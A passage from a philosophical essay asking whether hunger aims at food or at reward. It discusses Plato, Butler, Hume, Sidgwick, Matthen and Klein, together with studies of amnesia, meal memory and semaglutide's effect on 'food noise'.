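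Refusing the machine is only moderate evidence against even the strong constitutive reading. People who refuse rely on a learned estimate of the value of a life they have never tried. A defender could say that they underestimate it, as Marge underestimated frog legs, though this is less convincing when people accept that the machine would feel better and refuse anyway. The evidence is also limited because the machine offers pleasant experiences, which may not be the same as reward signals.

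The surveys also concern a whole life, while hunger is only one drive. A person could refuse the machine because of what they want for their children, and still want only a pleasant signal when they open the fridge. Turner's choice between the pizza and the pleasure of eating it bears more directly on the goal of hunger. Nobody seems to have surveyed people on that choice, but it would be easy to do when they are hungry before lunch and again when they are full.

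## What does hunger feel as if it is for?

A person deciding whether to eat pizza usually isn't thinking about reward signals. Philosophers have tried for more than two thousand years to say what such a person notices wanting, and most have said it is food, or eating, rather than the pleasure of eating. People may describe their own hunger inaccurately, but a theory of hunger's goal should still explain why hunger feels the way it does.

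### Drink, or good drink?

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates argues that thirst is a desire for drink and hunger a desire for food, but not for any particular kind of drink or food. A thirsty person may want a cold drink, but only because they are also hot.

Socrates then considers the objection that everyone desires good things, so a thirsty person must want *good* drink. He answers that when terms come in pairs, qualifying one requires qualifying the other. The greater is greater than the less, for example, and the much greater is greater than the much less. Thirst without qualification is therefore for drink without qualification. But this doesn't show that anyone's thirst is unqualified, since every desire may include a wish for something good.

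His next argument is more persuasive. Some thirsty people refuse to drink. Plato has Socrates say that something in the soul "bids" them drink, while something else, which comes from reasoning, forbids it. If thirst were a desire for good drink, a thirsty hiker who found a stream and knew it was polluted would not want the water, but most of us would expect the hiker to want it anyway.

The hiker is a problem for de Font-Reaulx, who thinks that every motivational state tracks basic value. He can say that drinking is the target state and basic value only the success metric, but then he has to explain why the hiker's estimate of the water's value stays high after the bad news. He had the same difficulty with the woman who still wanted the stimulation she had begged her family to keep from her.

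Paul Shorey, who translated the *Republic*, notes that Plato refines his description of thirst in another dialogue, the *Philebus*, where it is strictly a desire to be filled by drink. For hunger, that would move the goal from eating towards restored energy balance, but only if "filled" means replenished, because a calorie-free jelly fills the stomach without replenishing the body.

### Food, or the pleasure of eating it?

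The eighteenth-century clergyman Joseph Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, distinguishes self-love, a general desire for one's own happiness, from particular appetites such as hunger, which are for external things. He argues that:

1. People enjoy eating food more than they would enjoy swallowing a stone.
2. This is possible only if they already have an appetite for food and none for stones.
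3. So the appetite is for the food itself and not for the pleasure of eating it.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepts the conclusion but thinks Butler overstated his case. Sidgwick could detect no desire preceding many of his own pleasures, especially those of sight, hearing and smell. Someone can enjoy the smell of a bakery without having wanted to smell it.

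One can also reject the second step by appealing to the brain's reward function. Something has to distinguish food from stones before anyone enjoys a meal, but it could be an innate rule that gives reward for food and not for stones. On the weak constitutive reading, this rule makes food the goal, so Butler's conclusion still holds. A supporter of the strong constitutive reading can accept the same rule and say that food matters only as a source of reward.

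Butler also answers the argument that because people's hunger is their own and satisfying it pleases them, they must be eating for their own pleasure. In that sense, he says, every action is for one's own pleasure, even revenge that leads to certain ruin. We would then need new words to distinguish calculating one's advantage from acting on a passion. People can make the same mistake about reward. Even if a reward signal accompanies everything a brain learns to do, it doesn't follow that the person was after the signal.

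#### Which comes first?

David Hume says in *Of the direct passions*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that most desires arise from pleasure and pain. The beauty of a suit of fine clothes, for example, gives pleasure, and that pleasure produces a desire for the suit. But he says hunger and a few other appetites come from an instinct that is "perfectly unaccountable". These appetites produce pleasure and pain instead of arising from them, so on his view porridge is pleasant because the person is hungry.

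This order agrees with the evidence from Chen's mice that AgRP activity makes food more rewarding, though hormones and neurons now explain some of what Hume found unaccountable. Homer's desire for a Milky Way is more like the desire for the suit, because it came from past pleasure. However, the cause of a desire doesn't settle what the desire is for, since an animal could be born wanting pleasure before it had felt any.

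Hume's claim creates a problem for the evidential reading. If hunger itself makes food good, the hungry person has no separate value to estimate. An evidentialist can reply that a shortage of food makes eating valuable, whether or not the person feels hungry. Matthen mentions a case where hunger occurs without a shortage of food. Some antipsychotic drugs cause hunger as a side effect, along with the release of ghrelin, a hormone that normally produces hunger. Suppose someone on such a drug is hungry again straight after a large dinner. On Hume's view, the drug has made a second dinner good for them, in the sense that they will enjoy it. An evidentialist would probably say that they are overestimating its value.

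#### Sidgwick's gourmand

Sidgwick, observing himself, describes hunger as "a direct impulse to the eating of food". He also looks forward to the pleasure of eating, but regards this as a second desire, which can lead to different behaviour. A gourmand, in whom the second desire is strong, may do things to make himself hungrier, or restrain his hunger during a meal to prolong and vary the pleasure.

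Restraint alone doesn't require two desires, since anyone who wants as much pleasure as possible will sometimes wait for it. Working up an appetite is more revealing, because it conflicts with the view that food is rewarding only for restoring balance. Suppose the gourmand's energy store is at 90, his set point is 100, and his deviation from it is measured as the square of the shortfall, as in one version of Keramati and Gutkin's model. Dinner takes him to 100, for a reward of 100. If a long walk first lowers his store to 80, the reward for dinner rises to 400, but the reward for the walk is −300. The total is still 100, or less with discounting, so he gains nothing by walking first.

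The walk makes sense if becoming hungry barely reduces his pleasure, if at all, and Sidgwick reports that this is true of him. He finds hunger painful only when he is ill or has to wait unusually long for food.

Sidgwick also describes a man who has fasted too long and eats more than he knows is good for him. According to Sidgwick, even while eating, the man doesn't think the pleasure is worth the harm and just feels an impulse to eat. Ainslie would explain the overeating by a temporary preference for a reward that is close. If Sidgwick is right that the pleasure doesn't seem worth it even then, Berridge's "wanting", which can increase without any increase in enjoyment, is a better explanation.

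Sidgwick found no evidence that babies begin by seeking only pleasure and come to want food because they associate it with pleasure. As far as he could tell, children have impulses towards external things as well as a desire for pleasure.

### An end to discomfort

Sidgwick thinks that other writers who describe hunger as a wish to escape an unpleasant feeling confuse two impulses. Aversion to pain is an impulse to leave one's present state for a different one, whereas desire is an impulse towards a particular result. Someone who can't satisfy their hunger may come to dislike being hungry, and this dislike may make them eat or suppress the hunger, which today they could do with a pill. The two impulses lead to different behaviour, so they can't be the same.

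Matthen argues against the relief view by imagining an organism that is always hungry and eats constantly, much as it breathes constantly. Eating never makes it less hungry, but hunger still moves it to eat. This organism is a problem for Russell's and Whyte's theories, because both identify hunger's object by what ends the hunger, and nothing ends this organism's hunger.

A defender of the relief view could answer that the organism eats to stop its hunger from getting worse. Suppose it is 10 units short of its set point, burns 4 units at each step and gets 4 back by eating. If its reward is the amount by which its shortfall shrinks, it gets 0 for eating and −4 for not eating. It would learn to eat even though its hunger never decreased.

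That answer doesn't work for Matthen's second case, a person with an eating disorder who knows they will stay hungry no matter what or how much they eat. Matthen sees no reason to deny that hunger moves this person in the same way as it moves anyone else. But the relief theory implies that this person must be eating from habit or for the taste. Neither case counts against reward in general, because each mouthful could produce a reward signal without reducing hunger.

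#### Pleasant hunger

Hunger can be pleasant, for example before a holiday feast, a point Matthen credits to Ombrato and Phillips (2021). They use "appetite" for a pleasant state of wanting to eat.

This suggests that a hungry person may be in two states at once, an unpleasant state of need and a pleasant attraction to food. A meal can satisfy either without the other. Bland canteen food may relieve the need but disappoint the person eating it, and someone may enjoy a tasting menu but still be peckish afterwards. Bacharach's account of AgRP activity is similar in that it combines the negative and positive views. If both states are part of hunger, hunger may have more than one goal.

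The unpleasant state still has to make people want to *eat*, not just to feel better. Hunger may do this in a similar way to pain. Someone who steps on a pin attends to the foot and protects it without first working out that this will relieve the pain. Hunger could likewise direct people to food by holding their attention on their lack of it. But hungry people often notice an empty stomach instead, and attending to that would explain a wish to fill the stomach, perhaps with water, better than a wish to eat.

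In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss describe feeling hungry as feeling attracted towards eating, and feeling full as feeling averse to it. On this view, a person can dislike being hungry even though hunger itself is a positive feeling about eating.

Smithies and Weiss also argue that feelings of attraction give people reasons to act, whereas a bare disposition to act does not. The learner at the street corner became disposed to turn left towards the bakery because reward had raised a number, and on their view that disposition would give it no reason to go. This is a difficulty for a purely causal reading, which might explain everything a hungry person does and still leave out why eating makes sense to them.

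#### Can people want the feeling itself?

*Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)* (Kinakin, 2026) examines a theory on which how an experience feels is entirely a matter of what it is about. On this theory, someone who tries to attend to their experience of honey finds only the honey's sweetness. If hunger is like this, a hungry person who attends to their hunger would find only food, eating or the state of their body, and it would be hard to explain how they could want the feeling itself to stop.

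But people do act on their own experiences, for instance by taking painkillers, and Kinakin counts this against the theory. People also take pills to dull their hunger, so ending the feeling can be a target state, but they usually choose to eat instead.

### A desire to eat and nothing else

Matthen calls hunger a "pure" desire to eat, meaning that it does not depend on a sensation or any other mental state. In his account, pleasure and disgust guide what people eat, while hunger governs when and how much. He cites four features of the experience in support.

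Matthen calls the first motivational immediacy. Hunger gives a person a reason to eat without help from any further desire or belief about what eating will achieve. He imagines himself at one in the afternoon, having had only coffee since seven. Normally he would notice his hunger and eat, but if he were absorbed in a difficult paper, he would do neither. If he were due at a PhD examination, he would want to eat but would put it off. He concludes that hunger differs from addiction and from snacking in front of the television, where people can act without paying attention to what moves them. The case of the absorbed reader is less clear than he suggests. A reader with a packet of biscuits on the desk might eat several without noticing, and might eat more when hungry than when full.

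The second feature, self-containment, is that to feel hungry is to be hungry, even if the person doesn't lack food. But because bored people sometimes want to eat and mistake this for hunger, Matthen limits hunger to desires produced by a characteristic pattern of hormones. He says that a feeling exactly like hunger would not be enough, so whether someone is hungry depends partly on something they can't feel.

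Matthen also points out that people attribute hunger to themselves, not to their stomachs. Hunger can come without pangs, and someone can lose it after a quick sandwich without feeling bloated. He thinks people recognise a stomach pain as a hunger pang because it comes with a desire to eat. If so, hunger isn't a desire to end the pangs.

The last feature is behavioural focus. Hunger is directed at a single kind of act, eating, whereas sad people may respond to a loss by mourning, seeking solitude or working harder. Thomas Nagel had described hunger as an attitude towards the edible parts of the world, which Matthen considers equivalent to his own description of it as an attitude towards eating. The difference could matter for someone fed through a tube, who receives food but does not eat it.

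#### Why hunger would be a desire

Matthen explains why hunger is a desire by appealing to movement. A barnacle feeds on what reaches it, so it never has to choose between eating and sleeping. An animal that travels to its food can't forage, rest and hide from a predator at the same time, so its needs compete for control of what it does next. Matthen argues that they compete by producing desires.

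De Font-Reaulx could use this argument as further support for a success metric, but the experience of being hungry and tired doesn't reveal what the metric is.

Matthen also compares hunger with perception. If someone seems to see a hand, they have some justification for believing that a hand is there, although other evidence could defeat it. Similarly, a hungry person has some reason to eat, although other reasons could defeat it. Matthen suggests that evolution made perception and hunger feel trustworthy because trusting them helped animals reproduce.

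Matthen's comparison, like Stampe's view, concerns hunger and not the reward signal, so it differs from the evidential reading, though the two may sound alike. Someone could accept the comparison and still think that the reward signal constitutes the value of what they eat.

### A command from the body?

The philosopher Colin Klein treats hunger as a command to eat and thirst as a command to drink, according to a review of his *What the Body Commands* (2015) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Many different conditions can cause such a signal, so it carries little information about any of them, but it always calls for the same kind of act. Another review repeats Klein's example of two people moving furniture, in which it is better for one to shout "Drop your end!" than to describe the problem.

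Plato's use of "bids" expresses an early version of the idea, though he places the source of the command in the soul and Klein places it in the body.

Klein distinguishes what hunger commands, which is to eat, from its function, which is to keep some bodily quantity within an acceptable range. In *Imperativism*, a blog post, he applies this distinction to headaches. Protecting your head may do nothing for a headache, but he thinks it is still clear what the headache commands, and that any problem would lie with his theory of what such sensations are for. By the same reasoning, someone who eats a calorie-free jelly obeys the command of hunger but does nothing for their energy supply.

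Matthen objects that a command gives people a reason to act only if they recognise the authority behind it. A stranger's order to eat a sandwich, for example, does not by itself give you a reason to eat it. Klein agrees, and says that people accept the body as an authority. But motivational immediacy means that hunger can motivate eating without this acceptance, as when a hungry dog eats without considering whether its body has authority.

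Klein could reply that accepting the body's authority takes no thought, only a disposition to do what the body demands. The dog would then accept it too. But a command accepted in this way is hard to distinguish from a desire. Matthen allows that desires are commands if "command" means any motivating state that doesn't assert a fact.

They also disagree about whether hunger belongs to the person. Klein, building on an observation by Richard Hall, argues that hunger comes unbidden, as sensations do, and that a person's beliefs and desires have to respond to it. Matthen accepts that people can't choose when to be hungry, but replies that they reason *from* hunger when they conclude that they should eat because they are hungry.

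On Matthen's account, a hunger striker wants to eat but has stronger reasons not to. On Klein's, the striker's body commands eating, and the striker might refuse without wanting to eat at all, in which case eating would be the body's goal but not the person's.

### Setting the descriptions beside the readings

None of these descriptions mentions a reward signal, so their bearing on the four readings is indirect.

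| Description | Strong constitutive | Weak constitutive | Evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plato: for drink or food, not good drink or food | Opposes | Compatible | Opposes, unless value is only the success metric | Silent |
| Butler: for food, not pleasure | Opposes, if the signal is pleasure | Compatible | Silent | Silent |
| Hume: hunger comes before the pleasure | Silent | Compatible | Opposes, if hunger itself makes food good | Opposes, if past reward is supposed to produce hunger |
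| Sidgwick: an impulse to eat, separate from the desire for pleasure | Opposes, if the signal is pleasure | Compatible | Silent | Opposes the idea that babies first seek only pleasure |
| Ombrato and Phillips: hunger can be pleasant | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Matthen: a pure desire to eat | Opposes | Partly supports | Silent about reward signals | Compatible for learning where to find food |
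| Klein: a command to eat | Opposes | Silent | Silent about reward signals | Silent |

People's descriptions of hunger are limited evidence against the strong constitutive reading. People notice wanting a target state, but they could still score outcomes by a signal they never notice, much as someone reaching for a cup notices the cup and not the pattern on their retina. The descriptions are stronger evidence against the claim that hungry people consciously pursue pleasure, but the strong reading doesn't require that claim.

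Most of the descriptions fit the weak constitutive reading, which makes food the goal, but they also fit Papineau's theory that hunger's goal depends on its evolutionary function. Only Matthen's description supports the weak reading over Papineau's theory, because one of his two definitions is that a desire makes its object rewarding. His other definition is that a desire gives a person a reason to act, and he assumes that the two definitions mostly apply to the same states.

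The definition based on reasons and the one based on reward could give different answers about whether someone wants to eat. A brain injury might leave a person unable to learn anything from the reward of a meal, but they might still feel hungry at lunchtime and go to the kitchen because of that hunger. This person wants to eat by the definition based on reasons but not by the one based on reward, and a strict version of the weak reading would also imply that they don't. Matthen's four features favour the first answer, since the injury need not have changed how hunger feels.

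## Can people tell from their feelings what their hunger aims at?

Philosophers' descriptions of hunger rarely mention reward, but Byrnes, in his exchange with de Font-Reaulx, said that people's feelings about innate drives, such as eating when hungry, match neither the constitutive nor the evidential reading of reward well. He gave little argument for this, and it isn't obvious what a match would feel like.

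### What a match would feel like

A hungry person's experience would match the strong constitutive reading only if they felt that the reward was the point of eating and that food was one way to get it. Someone chewing sugar-free gum may feel something like this, since they want the taste and don't mind getting no nourishment.

The pleasure of eating would match the evidential reading only if it felt like information about something beyond itself. A runner who craves crisps after a race and concludes that they must be short of salt treats a feeling about food roughly this way. So does a parent who tells a child to try an olive and see whether it's nice.

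It's harder to say what experience would match the weak constitutive reading. Perhaps a person would have to feel that porridge is worth eating because their brain is set up to reward it, but hardly anyone has that thought when hungry.

The best argument for Byrnes's remark is that an ordinary lunch resembles none of these examples. Someone gets hungry, thinks of soup and goes to get some. The soup tastes good, but the taste doesn't seem to be the purpose of the trip or a sign of anything else. People's feelings about being hungry also vary too much for one label, since the same person can enjoy hunger before a feast and resent it on a diet. Byrnes's model would explain this, because in it the innate system rates the thought of being hungry like any other thought, and drives other than hunger affect the rating.

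The best objection to the remark is that people can use evidence without being aware of it. Someone reaching for a cup isn't aware of using evidence of its distance, so evidence of value needn't feel like evidence either. But a supporter of the strong constitutive reading can similarly reply that the reward signal could go unnoticed. If both replies work, people's feelings can't help us choose between the two readings.

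Even the olive example is ambiguous, because the child may be finding out whether olives are worth eating or only whether the next one will be pleasant. It would help to know how people react when a pleasure misleads them. A hiker who enjoyed a snack and then learned that it contained no calories would probably feel cheated, while the person with the gum wouldn't. So Byrnes seems to be right that neither label fits people's feelings in general, although each fits some.

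### Russell on knowing one's own desires

Russell would have put little trust in these feelings. He thought we discover our own motives the same way we discover other people's, by observing what we do and inferring a desire that could have prompted it. When a hungry man says to himself "Oh, I do want my lunch", he has a conscious desire, which for Russell differs from an unconscious one only because the man has put it into words.

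Russell's evidence is that people are often wrong about their motives. People may sincerely deny being envious when their friends can see that they are. Russell thinks they have never inferred that they are envious, whereas the usual explanation is that they hide the envy from themselves. He thinks they reject the charge because they can't remember ever explicitly wishing their rival harm.

Russell thinks that when we are hungry, we feel dissatisfied and then form a theory about what would end the dissatisfaction. Only experience can show whether the theory is right. This view fits his definition of desire. The appetite-suppressing pill is a problem for that definition, but his point about self-knowledge could be right even if the definition is wrong. If hunger's goal depends on what reinforces behaviour, or on what hunger evolved to do, a hungry person can't observe that directly either.

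However, people's mistakes about their desires don't show that they have to infer all of them, because people also make mistakes about things they see directly. Someone sitting still in a long meeting can know that they want lunch before they do anything about it. Russell could reply that they have noticed other things, such as an ache or repeated thoughts about sandwiches. But nobody else in the room would have that evidence, so their knowledge of their own hunger is less like their knowledge of other people's than Russell suggests.

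Matthen adds that someone who feels hungry can't be wrong about *who* is hungry. If signals from someone else's body made me feel hungry, I would be the hungry one. But even on his account, a bored person can mistake a desire to eat for hunger.

### Eating lunch twice

*What Causes Humans to Begin and End a Meal?* (Rozin, Dow and colleagues, 1998) describes two patients with amnesia so severe that they remembered almost nothing from more than a minute earlier. On three occasions each, the researchers offered them a second lunch 10 to 30 minutes after the first. Both patients readily ate it, and they usually started on a third lunch offered after a similar interval. If hunger and fullness depended only on the state of the body, the first lunch should have put them off the second whether or not they remembered it. Rozin and colleagues concluded that people start and stop eating largely because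 of what they remember about their last meal.

Brain damage could also have made the patients worse at sensing fullness. *Memory and eating* (Parent, Higgs and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study of H.M., who lost much of his memory after surgery for epilepsy. He often said he was neither hungry nor full, even straight after a meal. One evening, researchers cleared away his dinner and served him an identical one within a minute. He ate most of it and still rated himself far from full. But three of four other patients with amnesia reported the usual drop in hunger after meals, so the researchers doubted that memory loss explained H.M.'s ratings.

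Suzanne Higgs and others later found two more patients who ate several meals in a row. These patients enjoyed a food less as they ate more of it, as most people do, so a failure to tire of the taste didn't cause their overeating. Zuniga, Stevenson and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of hippocampal damage on appetitive control*, asked people how much they wanted some snacks before and after lunch. Healthy people wanted them much less after lunch, although their liking for the taste changed less. A patient with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, ate a similar lunch and reported wanting the snacks just as much as before.

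These studies involve only a few patients, many of whom also had damage in other brain regions. Eating a second lunch also doesn't prove that a patient was hungry. Someone who believes they haven't eaten and is served lunch at lunchtime may eat it simply because people usually eat then.

### The soup bowl

Brunstrom, Burn and colleagues (2012), in *Episodic Memory and Appetite Regulation in Humans*, tested the effect of memory in 100 people without amnesia. They used a hidden pump connected to the bottom of a soup bowl to add or remove tomato soup while someone was eating. Half the volunteers saw a 300 ml portion and half saw 500 ml, but within each half, some ate 300 ml and others ate 500 ml. The volunteers then rated their hunger for three hours.

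| Time after the soup | Did the amount eaten affect hunger? | Did the amount seen affect hunger? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Yes | No |
| 1 hour | No | No |
| 2 hours | No | Yes |
| 3 hours | No | Yes |

Two and three hours later, people who had seen the larger portion were less hungry, regardless of how much they had eaten. In a separate check, 20 people poured out the amount they remembered eating two hours earlier. Those who had seen 500 ml but eaten 300 ml poured about 601 ml on average, and those who had seen 300 ml but eaten 500 ml poured about 475 ml.

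The extra 200 ml of soup contained only about 76 calories, so the study doesn't rule out that people can feel the difference between a small lunch and a big one. Neither amount had a significant effect on ratings of fullness. Brunstrom and colleagues consider whether people who saw the small portion reported more hunger because it had disappointed them, but they would expect disappointment to show up immediately.

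The ratings alone can't distinguish between two explanations of the result. People may have inferred how hungry they were from what they remembered eating, as Russell would expect, with some of them getting it wrong. Or the memory may have changed how hungry they actually were. Matthen favours the second kind of explanation, since he says that a false belief about the last meal can cause the body to release ghrelin and produce genuine hunger.

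Other experiments also measured eating. In one described by Parent and colleagues, volunteers ate a pizza lunch and came back three hours later to taste cookies. Those who first wrote about the lunch ate fewer cookies than those who wrote about a topic of their choice. Writing about the previous day's lunch had no such effect. In a later experiment, recalling that day's lunch reduced eating after three hours but not after one. Several research groups have since found that recalling a meal reduces later eating, but across these studies it had no consistent effect on how hungry people said they were.

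### Do people learn what hunger feels like?

On Russell's view, people would have to learn from experience what their discomfort is for. Matthen accepts that people have to interpret stomach pangs, but not the desire to eat itself.

The soup study offers some indirect evidence of learning. The next day, all the volunteers judged how filling a 400 ml bowl of the same soup would be, and those who had seen the larger portion the day before expected it to be more filling. Brunstrom and colleagues suggest that these people remembered being less hungry after the soup and attributed this to the soup. If so, people learn what to expect from a food partly from their feelings, even when a trick has influenced those feelings.

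Some psychologists thought people could also fail to learn to recognise hunger. In the 1960s, Stanley Schachter was sympathetic to Hilde Bruch's claim that obese people don't know when they are physiologically hungry. He and his colleagues found that slimmer airline crew wanted to eat after a westbound flight across the Atlantic, because they had gone many hours without food. Heavier crew didn't, apparently because it wasn't a mealtime where they had landed. Matthen says later research has found Schachter's work inadequate, mainly as an explanation of obesity. He also objects that the time of day can cause real hunger, so someone who gets hungry at set times isn't necessarily misreading their body.

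None of this tests whether people have to learn that hunger is for food. Newborns start sucking before they have had much chance to learn what milk does. But an adult's confidence that they want food could still come partly from thousands of meals that ended their hunger, and that wouldn't make it less accurate.

### When thoughts of food go quiet

Drugs such as semaglutide and tirzepatide, which imitate hormones that the gut releases after eating, let people compare how they feel with a strong drive to eat and with a weaker one. Many describe a reduction in "food noise", meaning persistent, intrusive thoughts about food. *Psychometric Properties of the Italian Food Noise Questionnaire (FNQ)* distinguishes this from craving, a desire for a specific food. A researcher interviewed by CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, compares food noise to background music that plays even when someone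 isn't physically hungry. If that is right, a person could stop having food noise and still get hungry.

People who take the Food Noise Questionnaire rate how far they agree with five statements and get a score out of 20. According to Holistic Primary Care's *A New Clinical Tool to Assess "Food Noise"*, the questionnaire's developers found it reliable when they tested it on people who weren't taking these drugs, 396 of whom completed it twice. But *Food Noise in Obesity*, a review, lists several competing definitions, which differ over whether the thoughts have to be distressing. Researchers haven't agreed on a score that separates food noise from ordinary thoughts about food.

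Arnaut, Duncan and colleagues, in *Retrospective Assessment of Food Noise Changes After Initiation of Injectable Semaglutide* (2026), surveyed 550 people taking semaglutide. Their median food noise score was 6, compared with 13 for the time before they started the drug. Patient Care Online (2025) had already reported the findings, citing a news release from Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide. Participants rated the earlier period from memory, and the survey had no comparison group. The 83% who were pleased with the drug might have remembered more food noise than they had actually had.

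Nautilus describes a 2026 study of 417 adults on a weight-loss programme, about a quarter of whom also took a GLP-1 drug. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, ran the programme and paid for the research. After a month, food noise had fallen by 4.05 points among people taking the drug and by 1.15 points among those on the programme alone, according to Neuroscience News' *GLP-1 Drugs Dramatically Reduce "Food Noise" in Weight Loss*. Some of the difference could come from expectation, since the people on the drug knew they were taking it.

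The most useful evidence comes from a trial that measured eating as well as feelings, reported in Penn Medicine's *Semaglutide sustains lower calorie intake for more than a year* (2026). Researchers randomly assigned 120 adults to semaglutide or a placebo for 60 weeks. At intervals, they gave everyone a standard breakfast and then let them eat lunch until they were comfortably full. At week 20, the semaglutide group reported less hunger and fewer thoughts about food than the placebo group. By weeks 40 and 60, many of these differences were no longer statistically significant, but the semaglutide group still ate 24% to 30% fewer calories. According to HealthDay (2026), the semaglutide group's lunch intake had fallen from its starting level by 292 calories more than the placebo group's at week 20, 240 more at week 40 and 270 more at week 60. Novo Nordisk partly funded the trial but had no role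 in conducting or analysing it.

Many patients worry that the drug has stopped working when some of their hunger returns. A record of what they eat would be a better guide to whether it still works, as Russell might have argued. But that doesn't show that they are wrong about how hungry they are. Patients on the drug had lost about 15% of their body weight, compared with 3% in the placebo group, and might have been much hungrier without it. They may also have felt as hungry as the placebo group before lunch but needed less food to become full.

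Tirzepatide produced a similar mismatch over a shorter period. In the randomized trial *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity*, people taking the drug had cut their lunch by about 525 calories more than the placebo group by the third week. They reported less hunger before eating, but the change in their appetite after a meal was no different from the placebo group's. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists and Weight Loss*, a review, describes semaglutide's effects on appetite ratings as consistent but often small. Reported hunger therefore only roughly predicts how much someone will eat, which is a simpler question than what their hunger aims at.

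### Does relief show that the goal belonged to someone else?

Some people are glad to be rid of food noise, and one might argue from this that hunger's goal was never fully theirs:

1. People feel relieved when a drug quietens their drive to eat.
2. People don't feel relieved at losing a goal that is fully their own.
3. So the goal of that drive was never fully their own.

The second premise isn't convincing, because people can want to be free of the thoughts a goal produces without wanting to be free of the goal. A parent whose missing child comes home is relieved to stop worrying, but the child's safety was the parent's own goal throughout. On some definitions, food noise consists of *unwanted* thoughts, so we should expect people to be relieved when it stops. People taking semaglutide also still eat, and presumably still want to.

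The relief may also come from the goal of managing weight. Most people in the survey by Arnaut and colleagues had obesity and were taking the drug for that purpose, and constant thoughts of food make weight harder to manage. Someone who had lost their appetite through illness and was trying to regain weight might be distressed to stop thinking about food. It would be odd to conclude from their feelings that hunger's goal belongs to the second person but not to the first.

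Matthen, who attributes hunger to the person, gives a more direct reason to reject the conclusion. He says that people who disagree about prescribing Ozempic (semaglutide) don't dispute that the fullness it produces is authentic. If a hormone can make someone truly hungry and a drug can make them truly full, a feeling's chemical cause doesn't show that the feeling is alien to them.

When a drug quiets food noise, the quiet would feel the same whether the drug had corrected an exaggerated sense of food's value, as an evidentialist might say, or had made the person underestimate it. The strong constitutive reading can also explain the relief, if the thoughts about food were more unpleasant than the extra eating was rewarding.

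### Knowing a goal and knowing what makes it one

A native speaker of English knows that "porridge" means porridge. They don't need a theory of how the word came to mean that, and thinking hard about it won't give them one. Knowing one's own goals may be similar. A hungry person can be quite sure that they want porridge, and be right, without knowing what makes porridge their goal.

The studies of memory and weight-loss drugs give reasons for caution about the first kind of knowledge, because they show that people's reports of hunger depend on what they remember and don't always match how much they eat. But the studies don't show that people are wrong to think that hunger is for food. The volunteers who misremembered their soup were wrong about the amount, and nobody mistook a desire for soup for some other desire.

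On most of the theories, people seem unable to get the second kind of knowledge by introspection. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that food is a goal because of how the reward system is organised, which nobody can feel. Papineau holds that food is a goal because of evolutionary history. If he is right, the copy that lightning assembles in a swamp has hunger that aims at nothing, but it couldn't discover this by attending to its hunger.

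Even on Smithies's theory, people can't tell from their feelings that pleasure makes porridge their goal. They can notice the pleasure they feel when they imagine porridge, but someone who thinks this pleasure is only a sign or an effect of the desire would feel the same thing.

"Constitutive" and "evidential" are answers to a question about how reward relates to a goal. So it's not surprising that people's feelings match neither label well, and this isn't evidence against either reading. People could learn more about whether they treat reward as evidence from the test with a second bowl of sweetened porridge, which they could also run on a friend.
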